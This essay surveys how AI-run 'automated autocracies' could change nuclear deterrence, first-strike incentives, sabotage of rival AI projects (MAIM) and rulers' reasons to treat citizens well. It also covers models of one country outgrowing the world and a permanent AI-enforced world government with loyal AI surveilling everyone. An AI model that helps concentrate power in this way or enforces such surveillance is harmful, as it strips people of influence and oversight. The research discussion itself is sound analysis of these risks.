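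A ruler kept in power by machines would also have more to lose from a war. Suppose a war carries a 10% chance that foreigners will overthrow him. If he expects his generals to remove him in ten years anyway, he would lose one year of expected rule by fighting. If machines would keep him in power for forty years, he would lose four. But a drone raid on a neighbour's border posts might carry only a 0.1% chance of bringing him down. Even with forty years ahead of him, he would lose only about two weeks of expected rule, and he may well think the raid is worth it.

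By this reasoning, other states could deter an automated autocrat from a large war more easily than from a series of small attacks. Nuclear weapons would make the small attacks safer for him. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder observed that two sides that both fear nuclear war may feel freer to fight below that level. Pakistan sent soldiers into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, about a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons.

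Foreign governments would also have to decide what to threaten. In the 1960s, American planners thought that being able to destroy about a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter Moscow. That threat might do less to deter a ruler who didn't need his population. Jimmy Carter's nuclear directive of 1980 put more weight on targeting the Soviet leadership and armed forces, and a similar threat to an automated autocrat would target his bunkers, data centres and robot factories. But if foreigners could destroy these without warning, he would find it harder to believe they would leave him alone, and he might strike first in a crisis.

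Deterrence also assumes that someone weighs the consequences before acting. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a computer warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. A regime that had replaced its officers with machines would have no officer to question such a warning. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that the speed, opacity and biases of AI make it harder to assume that the threat of mutual destruction will produce caution. A ruler could keep the launch decision for himself, but he would still depend on machines for his information.

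### Could AI take away the protection of nuclear weapons?

A nuclear arsenal protects a ruler only if enough of it would survive a nuclear attack to strike back. This is called a second-strike capability. An attacker could try to remove it by destroying every weapon at once, cutting the communications needed to order a launch, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* a cost the attacker pays either way. The attacker breaks even when

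π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

so the prize has to be worth at least

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. With a 50% chance of success, the prize must be worth 1,020. At 90% it needs to be worth only 122, and at 99% about 20. If better AI raised the odds that far, it could make a first strike tempting for a much smaller prize.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI might weaken deterrence by making military equipment cheap. Today an attacker can overwhelm missile defences because missiles cost less than the interceptors that stop them. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work, which makes up much of the cost of aerospace products, and cut the price of military hardware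 roughly tenfold. If one country's interceptors fell further, to $100,000 each, while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the cost advantage.

The leading country could then afford large numbers of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites, which can find a stationary one up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The same radar satellites would look for truck-mounted missile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He thinks this could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

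Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make such a strike practical. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and navies design submarines to be quieter than the noise around them. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single surviving one could carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also play submarine recordings underwater, drive decoy trucks, or hang netting over roads. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so a country far behind in AI could still use them.

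Missile defence may be harder still. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but would not stop Russia's. Attackers can add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors, and they can avoid missile defences by sending a nuclear weapon by underwater drone. Destroying the enemy's headquarters may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with orders to follow if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

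The two sides disagree partly about speed. Pimpale's scenario depends on one country building satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rival can respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could create periods of vulnerability, especially if better analysis of existing satellite images let one side find launchers without the other noticing. But nobody can rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine, so a president who attacked because an AI system claimed to have located all of China's nuclear weapons would risk losing American cities if the system was wrong.

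For the next several years, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for large arsenals such as Russia's and China's. Their case is weaker for North Korea, which has far fewer weapons to find and whose submarines are easier to track than American or Russian ones. AI might therefore remove the nuclear protection of small autocracies first, while large ones still have theirs.

A ruler who feared this could spread out his launchers and let local commanders fire them if they lost contact with him. Winter-Levy points out that both steps make an accident more likely. A dictator who relies on human officers has another reason for caution, because an officer who can launch a missile can also threaten him. An automated autocrat could give the same authority to a machine without fearing a coup. This would make his deterrent harder to destroy but also increase the risk of accidental war.

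### Sabotage before a rival gets too far ahead

A country that expects a rival's AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless has a strong reason to stop that AI early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base *Superintelligence Strategy* on this incentive. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because each government would expect this, none would openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

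The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on its rival's project, then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. Each government should know these steps in advance, so that it doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war.

For this to work, governments must be able to see what their rivals are building and reach the data centres where they build it. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to put large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to agree on inspections. Governments also need a threshold for acting. The main one Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Data centres that only run ordinary services should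 be safe.

Critics doubt each of these conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could hide a data centre underground or split the training among many sites. They also doubt that a rival would know when to act, because AI improves gradually and no single advance is as unmistakable as a missile launch. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also depends on someone being able to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time, but its author, David Abecassis, fears that a recursion might take only days or weeks.

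Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that the largest data centres give off too much heat to go underground easily. They also think a vague threshold can be enough. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down the grid.

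Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a different objection. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or carries on until someone sabotages it. If sabotage works 80% of the time, carrying on still leaves a 20% chance of success. The threat therefore deters only if sabotage would do the country more harm than losing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would escalate, and that protecting the project would use up money that could have gone into research. Their answer strengthens the case for deterrence, but it makes the plan depend more on the threat of wider war.

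Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim of sabotage can threaten war too. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project was too dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them, and the arrangement would be dangerously unstable.

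In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because it is a form of prevention, like the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, so the comparison now makes MAIM look much more dangerous.

Others propose reducing the reasons to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making a country's AI industry more resilient. A country that expects to survive falling behind for a time has less reason to bomb its rival's data centres.

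These plans would do little for people living under an automated autocracy. MAIM aims to prevent one state from dominating the others. Its threshold is AI that improves itself without human help, and a ruler could run his police on year-old models in a modest data centre without coming near that threshold. Agreeing to inspections might even make him safer, because rivals who could see that he wasn't seeking dominance would have less reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM would lock in the existing balance of power and give up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

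A foreign government could in principle use the same cyberweapons to shut down his surveillance system. But doing so to help his subjects would give him a reason to refuse inspections and hide his data centres, which would make it harder to tell whether he was building something that threatened everyone else.

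## Does rivalry between states still give rulers a reason to treat their people well?

A foreign state that threatens a ruler can help his subjects without meaning to. If he needs soldiers and taxes to keep up with his neighbours, he may have to offer his people something in return. He may also worry that skilled subjects will leave for another country, or that his officials will notice how much better people live there. These pressures only help his subjects if they have something he needs, and the ruler of an automated autocracy would need much less from them.

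### Soldiers, taxes and votes

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built their states largely to fight one another. Wars cost more than rulers owned, so rulers had to get men and money from subjects who could resist, and they often granted rights in return for cooperation. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years but recalled it in 1640, because he had no other way to pay for a war against the Scots. Within a year he had accepted a law requiring Parliament to meet at least every three years.

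A ruler who needs only money can bargain with the rich, but one who needs millions of soldiers has to offer something to the poor as well. *Forged Through Fire* (Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, 2017) traces modern democracy to wars that required both money and mass armies. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, when many working men still couldn't vote, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over thirty. Prime Minister David Lloyd George later wrote that conscription had made people see the injustice of forcing men to risk their lives for a policy they had no say in. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

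Soldiers' families could gain in other ways. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments raised taxes on the wealthy during the world wars to make up for the sacrifices of those who fought. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

Von Knebel (2026) points out in *Tearing at the Seams?* that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. He cites a statistical study of countries where some men still lacked the vote. Without conscription, such a country had about a 1.5% chance of extending the vote to more men in a given year. With conscription, the chance was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime.

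The same study found no link between conscription and moves to democracy in general. Governments could let soldiers vote without letting them choose who ruled. All German men could vote for the imperial parliament from 1871, but the chancellor answered to the emperor.

Many rulers raised huge armies without giving even that much. Russia drafted serfs for 25 years at a time in the early nineteenth century. The Soviet Union had more than eleven million people under arms in 1945. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, note that governments raising such armies have often put soldiers on an equal footing with other citizens, which need not mean democracy. China's communists, for example, took land from landlords in the 1940s while recruiting peasants to fight, but did not hold competitive elections.

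Rulers could also take back what they had offered. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in power in France, the king of Prussia promised his people a national assembly. Napoleon lost at Waterloo the next month, and Prussia had no elected national parliament until the revolution of 1848.

Needing people was therefore not enough to make a ruler grant them rights. They also had to be able to refuse his demands, and Russian serfs mostly couldn't. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign rivalry makes rulers demand more, since they have reason to collect as much as they can anyway. If it doesn't, war may have mattered more because it gave subjects a good moment to bargain than because it increased what rulers demanded.

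Rivalry between states sometimes improved people's lives without giving them power. After losing the Crimean War in 1856, Russia freed its serfs in 1861 and shortened military service in 1874, with further reductions for men who had been to school. Philippe Aghion, Torsten Persson and Dorothée Rouzet found in a 2012 study that governments facing military threats tended to invest more in primary education. A government with a robot army would not have this military reason to teach children to read.

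### How railways made the mass army and missiles shrank it

States have not always needed millions of soldiers. Onorato and colleagues studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that the mass army depended on a particular stage of technology. Before railways, an army took much of its food from the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies had to keep moving because they soon ate all the food nearby, and an army of several million would have starved.

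Railways let states move far more men, food and ammunition. The average great power at war had 1.7% of its population in the armed forces in the nineteenth century and 3.4% in the twentieth. After about 1970, when precise missiles let states destroy distant targets with fewer people, the share fell back to roughly its level before railways. The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall, because the great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

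If this explanation is right, ordinary people owed some of their bargaining power to a technology that later weapons made less important. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth worry that drones are already reducing politicians' incentive to listen to voters. They ask whether the alliance between political equality and private property will survive once ordinary people matter less to national defence, in a passage quoted in the Marginal Revolution post *Forged Through Fire* (2017).

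Russia's war in Ukraine shows that armies still need soldiers despite drones, but also that a modern autocrat may have to offer them little besides money. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The government has since relied heavily on money to attract recruits. In July 2024 the city of Moscow was offering volunteers a signing bonus of 1.9 million roubles, then about $22,000. These volunteers were paid better than serfs had been for their service, but still had no more say in how Russia was governed.

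Taxpayers might keep their bargaining power longer than soldiers do. Von Knebel suggests that the need to tax citizens could still restrain a government that no longer drafts them. That restraint would last only while most of the country's income came from people rather than machines.

### Competing for people who can leave

Europe's rulers also competed for people and money that could move. The economic historian Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that Europe's division into many states restrained them, because a ruler who overtaxed his merchants could lose them to a neighbour. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr adds that thinkers with unwelcome ideas could find protection across a border. John Locke, for example, fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683 and returned only after James II lost the English throne. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe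 had this competition because nobody managed to rebuild an empire like Rome's there.

Competition between states often helped people only after they had left. In October 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France. At least 150,000 Protestants escaped despite his ban on leaving, and within weeks the ruler of Brandenburg offered them land and tax exemptions. About 20,000 accepted. The prospect of losing them hadn't stopped Louis, just as the prospect of losing physicists didn't stop Hitler from driving Jewish scientists out of German universities. One of those physicists, Hans Bethe, later led the theoretical division of the American atomic bomb project.

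People who couldn't leave gained much less. Russian landowners also competed for peasants until a law code of 1649 tied the peasants permanently to the land.

Automation would leave states with fewer people worth competing for. Von Knebel notes that skilled people are still a bottleneck in AI development and that Chinese companies have recruited engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. A ruler who needed a few thousand such engineers could give them large salaries and a pleasant suburb free of censorship, while treating everyone else as badly as before.

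He would also want to attract the owners of AI companies and data centres, who would probably ask for secure property and low taxes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that AI companies could book their profits in tax havens and that governments competing for them might keep cutting taxes. If few people earned wages, the lost tax revenue would leave less money to support the rest, so competition between states could make the poor worse off, even though it once protected merchants from greedy kings.

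### A richer country next door

Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that foreign prosperity weakened officials' faith in communism, and the recollections of two Soviet politicians fit his argument. Boris Yeltsin, then a member of the Soviet parliament, stopped at a supermarket near Houston in September 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people. Mikhail Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and recalled wondering why people at home lived worse.

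Other rulers have responded differently to the same kind of comparison. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978, and China began its market reforms that December. Hundreds of millions of people eventually escaped poverty, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. South Korea has been much richer than North Korea for decades, and North Korea's rulers have responded largely by punishing people who watch South Korean films.

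Even if machines replaced most officials, a foreign example could still change the ruler's own mind. Gorbachev's doubts mattered so much because he was the ruler. But an automated country might be as rich as its neighbours, so its ruler would have to admire their freedom rather than their wealth.

### When rivalry speeds up the replacement of people

Rivalry between states pushes governments to acquire whatever helps them win wars, and for much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that included large numbers of willing people. Suppose a human soldier costs a government $30,000 a year ($20,000 in pay and $10,000 in schooling, pensions and other benefits), while a robot that fights equally well costs $60,000. With $3 billion a year, the government can have 100,000 soldiers or 50,000 robots, so a threatening neighbour gives it a reason to recruit more people and keep them content.

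If the price of a robot falls to $10,000, $3 billion buys 300,000 of them. A ruler with no enemies could still keep his human soldiers, out of habit or because he distrusted robots. That would be much harder if a rival had 300,000 robots across the border.

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to the economy and the civil service as well as the army. If some countries hold back on automation to keep their citizens influential, the countries where citizens have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. The paper therefore regards limits on AI's role as mostly stopgaps unless countries agree on them. Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue more broadly in *International Studies Quarterly* (2024) that competition between states selects for whatever form of government is strongest. In their words, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

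There is some evidence that rivalry speeds up the adoption of new technology. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. But faster adoption has not always made people less necessary. Railways, for example, made states want more soldiers. The pessimistic argument depends on AI substituting for people, as precise missiles did for infantry, rather than making each extra person more useful.

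In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what elites in each country stand to lose. Industrialisation made democracy less frightening to the rich, because voters can't divide up a car factory as easily as a landed estate, and because factory owners also benefit from public schools. It also made refusing democracy more dangerous, since workers lived together in cities and governments needed mass armies. Full automation would undo both changes. Owners would gain nothing from educating people who did not work, and would have little to fear from strikes or from men refusing to fight.

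Garfinkel thinks a large decline in democracy is more likely than not in the long run, partly because dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the past five thousand years. That history supports his view less strongly than his argument about automation does. He gives examples of trends that reversed after a few centuries, including democracy in ancient Greece, but does not count how many trends lasted. Christianity and Islam, for example, have been spreading for far longer.

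Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, also compare AI revenue to oil revenue. They expect AI to give governments even less reason to invest in their people, because oil runs out and takes some workers to produce. But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109.

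According to research that Drago and Laine cite, the threat of revolt made rulers such as Oman's more generous. Rivalry between states contributed to that threat in Oman, where neighbouring South Yemen armed and sheltered the rebels who fought the government until the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine doubt that a revolt could threaten a government with advanced AI, and foreign weapons might not be enough to change that.

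One response is to pass laws in advance that share the wealth from AI. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments start taxing the tokens that AI models process before losing their incentive to look after citizens. Drago and Laine fear that a country that used such a tax to pay everyone a basic income would fall behind its rivals.

The fear that a state would fall behind its rivals by supporting its people is easy to exaggerate. Take two states with fully automated economies of the same size. One reinvests everything and grows 20% a year. The other gives its people 10% of its output, so it reinvests less and grows 18%. After ten years, the second state's economy would be about 15% smaller than its rival's, which could matter in a war. But if the country was rich enough to keep everyone comfortable on 1% of its output, the gap after ten years would be less than 2%.

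Rivalry would therefore give a rich automated state only a weak reason to let its people go hungry, but a much stronger reason to stop them from making decisions. An officer who takes ten minutes to approve each strike, for example, could lose a battle to a system that takes a second. People might live well but have almost no influence, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment. Their comfort would then depend on the ruler's goodwill, since he could afford to be generous but would gain nothing from it.

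### What a ruler facing rivals might still want from people

People may remain useful for longer than these arguments assume. Carvalho recounts that in 2023 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to cause mass joblessness. By January 2025, though, Carvalho could cite a model that outperformed 89% of human programmers in coding contests, and models have improved a great deal since. Physical work is a better reason to think people will remain useful. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that autonomous forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. While people did that work, a ruler at risk of war would have a reason to keep them healthy, trained and reasonably content.

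This would help workers only if they could refuse to work. A regime with good surveillance and a few reliable police robots could force mechanics to repair the rest of its robots, much as Russia forced serfs to fight. Frightened mechanics might work slowly or sabotage the machines, so the regime would probably benefit from treating them somewhat better, though that might mean only decent food and a bonus.

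Free societies may also be better at inventing things, in which case a ruler who silenced his people would fall behind. Von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies were less innovative, but also other studies that found no such link. He sees no obvious reason why democracies would keep any advantage once AI systems did most of the inventing.

Even with automated laboratories, a dictator could reject a true result because he disliked it. In 1948 the Soviet government banned modern genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, which set back Soviet biology for years. The next year officials planned a similar attack on relativity and quantum mechanics. They called it off, reportedly after the leader of the atomic bomb project warned that the bomb depended on both. Rivalry with the United States protected free inquiry in this case, but only for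 the physicists Stalin needed, and in an automated autocracy the researchers a ruler needs might be machines.

A rival power also needs friends abroad, and they may care how it treats its own people. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the historian Mary Dudziak shows that American officials came to see that racial segregation helped Soviet propaganda, especially in Asia and Africa. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was damaging the country's foreign relations, and two years later the court ruled against segregated schools. The Cold War gave the government a reason to side with Black Americans, but it was not the main cause of the change, since they had been fighting segregation for decades.

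Automation would not directly remove this kind of pressure, which comes from a state's need for foreign support rather than for its own people's work. But this pressure is unreliable. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and its allies wanted its air bases in the Azores too much to object. Foreign governments that no longer depend on their own people may also care less about how other states treat theirs.

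A more selfish reason for allies to prefer a government with limits on its power is that somebody can hold it to its promises. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained control over English public spending, and the government could eventually borrow far more, and more cheaply, than earlier kings had. An automated autocrat who wanted allies to trust him with chips or military secrets might offer to share power with a parliament or a court. But the allies would have little reason to believe him if every soldier was a robot that obeyed only him. To make the promise credible, he would have to give the parliament or court control of some of the robots.

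## What happens if the autocracy outgrows its rivals or has none?

Sanctions, deterrence and invasion all need another state strong enough to carry them out. If an automated autocrat's economy and army were far ahead of everyone else's, he could ignore all three. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to dominate the world. A state might gain that lead by winning a war, by building far better AI before its rivals could sabotage the project, or by growing faster than they do. Faster growth would be harder for other states to prevent, because a country that gets rich at home gives them no invasion to deter.

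### How a larger economy could leave the rest behind

Tom Davidson explains how this could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. An American economy eight times as large as Britain's would still be eight times as large in a hundred years. AGI could end this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The larger an economy became, the faster it would grow. Davidson represents this with the equation

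*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's size at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* measures how strongly size raises growth. An economy of size *Y* grows at a rate of *kY* a year. If *k* is 0.001, an economy of 60 starts out growing at 6% a year and an economy of 40 at 4%:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
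| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output after 16 years and eight months. That is impossible, so the equation can describe only a period of acceleration before some physical limit. Davidson thinks the limit may be far off, since factories and robots might eventually double in number within weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, a country with a lead would keep it but not widen it.

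### What could hold the leader back

Countries that trade extensively with each other grow much like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a leading country would therefore need to start with more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks AGI could give the United States that much, since a gain like Britain's during the industrial revolution would raise its share to about 70%. China might also reach more than half, and the United States and its allies together already produce that much.

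This obstacle depends on the rivals cooperating. Suppose the leader has an economy of 40, and three equal countries share the other 60. If the three trade as one economy, they have 600 after 15 years and the leader has 100. If they don't trade with one another, they have less than 29 each, or 86 in total, and the leader has overtaken all three combined. An autocrat with a large but not dominant economy would have good reason to keep other countries quarrelling.

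No country makes everything it needs, so the leading country would also lose by cutting off trade. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade reduces every country's output to a third. The leading country keeps its share of the world economy, and Davidson expects fast growth to make up the loss quickly. The recovery time depends on the size of the economy when trade ends. By his equation, an economy that has fallen from *Y* to a third of *Y* needs 2/(*kY*) years to recover. With *k* at 0.001, an economy of 60 needs 33 years, one of 600 needs a little over three years, and one of 6,000 needs four months. Foreign suppliers could therefore restrain a ruler who was just beginning to pull ahead, but could hardly restrain him once his economy was doubling every month. He might also avoid most of the loss by reducing imports gradually, or by threatening to stop trading unless others accepted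 his terms.

Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Everyone behind the leader can copy methods that the leader had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Copying may need very little information. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

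Much of the copying would happen through ordinary business. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would profit by selling their systems abroad. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid many of these sales, which would make the country poorer for a time. Companies would lobby against this, and many voters would object to excluding friendly democracies.

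Davidson suggests that a small group that had seized power could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and so block any sale that helped other countries catch up. An automated autocracy would therefore be better placed than a democracy to outgrow the world, but only if it already led in AI and had a very large economy. Today that means a regime in the United States or China. A small dictatorship that relied on imported robots would be left behind. Even a very disciplined regime would have to stop spies and hackers, and foreign engineers could try to reverse-engineer any robot it exported.

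Members of a trading bloc might also hesitate because the bloc could later split. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. A single government doesn't have this problem, because it can stop part of its own economy from breaking away, and an autocrat could do so more easily than most.

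Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to try this, by extending their chip controls, which would leave the autocracies behind. A temporary lead could also become permanent in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, and a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would be very hard to catch.

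### When does a lead keep growing?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when a lead in AI fades and when it becomes self-reinforcing. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Some versions add a gap in other capital, such as factories. Together these gaps determine how much richer the leader is.

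When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, two equations describe the race:

d*x*/d*t* = *λ*ₓ*x* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *λ*_z *z*

Here *x* is the gap in AI quality between the leader and its rivals, and *z* is the gap in how widely they use AI. If rivals can copy the leader, *λ*ₓ and *λ*_z are negative and each gap tends to close. But the leader learns from using its AI widely (*β*), and better AI is worth using more widely (*ρ*). The lead grows if *βρ* is greater than *λ*ₓ*λ*_z.

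Suppose copying alone would close each gap at 20% a year, so both *λ*s are −0.2, and the two gaps start equal. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps shrink at 10% a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow at 10% a year, even though the rivals copy just as fast.

A hardware shortage slows the leader because it can't run as much AI as it wants. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, and if it does so fast enough, the shortage protects its lead by holding back poorer rivals even more. The quality gap can also widen by itself if better AI is better at improving AI, in which case *λ*ₓ is positive.

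Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted between three months and two years. Depending on its length and on how quickly investment responded, the two sides converged in 20% to 24% of the runs, and the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 39% to 62%. In the rest, the lead tended to grow slowly, and the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

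These shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as a forecast. They depend heavily on the range chosen for *λ*ₓ, which ran from −0.3 to 0.5. In about 2,500 runs, five eighths of the total, Sytsma therefore assumed that AI would speed up its own improvement enough to widen the quality gap. The leader became 100 times as rich in 1,942 of those runs, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. For a reader who doubts that AI will improve itself in this way, the model is evidence that extreme dominance within 20 years is unlikely.

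The simulations also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy restricted the leader's chips, supplies and construction of new hardware. Where AI was speeding up its own improvement, this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases, and otherwise delayed it by about 16 months on average. Acting earlier could raise the success rate to around 25%. Where AI was not speeding up its own improvement, the policy prevented the gap in 93% of cases, even when the leader was already five times as rich. A milder policy, which limited how widely other countries adopted the leader's AI, prevented less than 1% of hundredfold gaps where AI was speeding up its own improvement and 19% where it was not.

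Even these results may be too hopeful, because the model assumes the follower can still restrict the leader's supplies. A country five times as rich as its rivals may already be making its own chips. Foreign governments would therefore do best to act early, before they can be sure the lead will last, but an early embargo could also provoke a war that waiting would have avoided.

A hundredfold economic lead would not necessarily give a country a decisive strategic advantage. If the leading country spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times its rival's entire annual output. Yet North Korea has resisted the United States and South Korea at an even greater economic disadvantage. A much poorer country with nuclear weapons might keep the autocrat's army out, but it could do little for the people he already ruled.

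### A ruler with no rivals left

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), if AI advances fast enough, the first country to build AGI could end up governing the world without anyone having planned it. The project that built AGI might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Other governments could perhaps preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chipmaking, until the leader gave them a copy of the model's weights. They would have to do this before the leader was strong enough to refuse.

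Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their earlier paper for Forethought, argue that nobody could remove such an institution once it had uncontested military and economic power and AI systems that stayed loyal. It could keep copies of everything important around the world, so a local attack or disaster would not destroy it. It would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its control.

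In the most extreme version, one loyal AI system would watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia processors whose combined computing speed was probably at least that of a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold each decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the annual cost would fall to about $20 trillion after twenty years, and at the fastest it would fall to little more than $2 trillion after ten.

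Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to go this far. They think that with enough resources it could last for millions of years. They assume that the institution is already dominant, so they explain how a ruler without rivals could prevent new ones from appearing, but not how he would get rid of existing ones. Their argument also applies to institutions that are not tyrannies. For example, the founders could let people change government policies by voting, but if they chose not to, nobody could make them reconsider.

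The economist Bryan Caplan was worried about world government before any of this writing on AGI. In Econlib (2005), he describes a dilemma for totalitarian regimes while freer countries exist. They need loyal successors, but they will fall behind unless potential successors learn from the outside world, and those who do may lose faith in the system. A world government would have no outside world to fall behind, so it could safely keep its future leaders ignorant. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the main technological danger.

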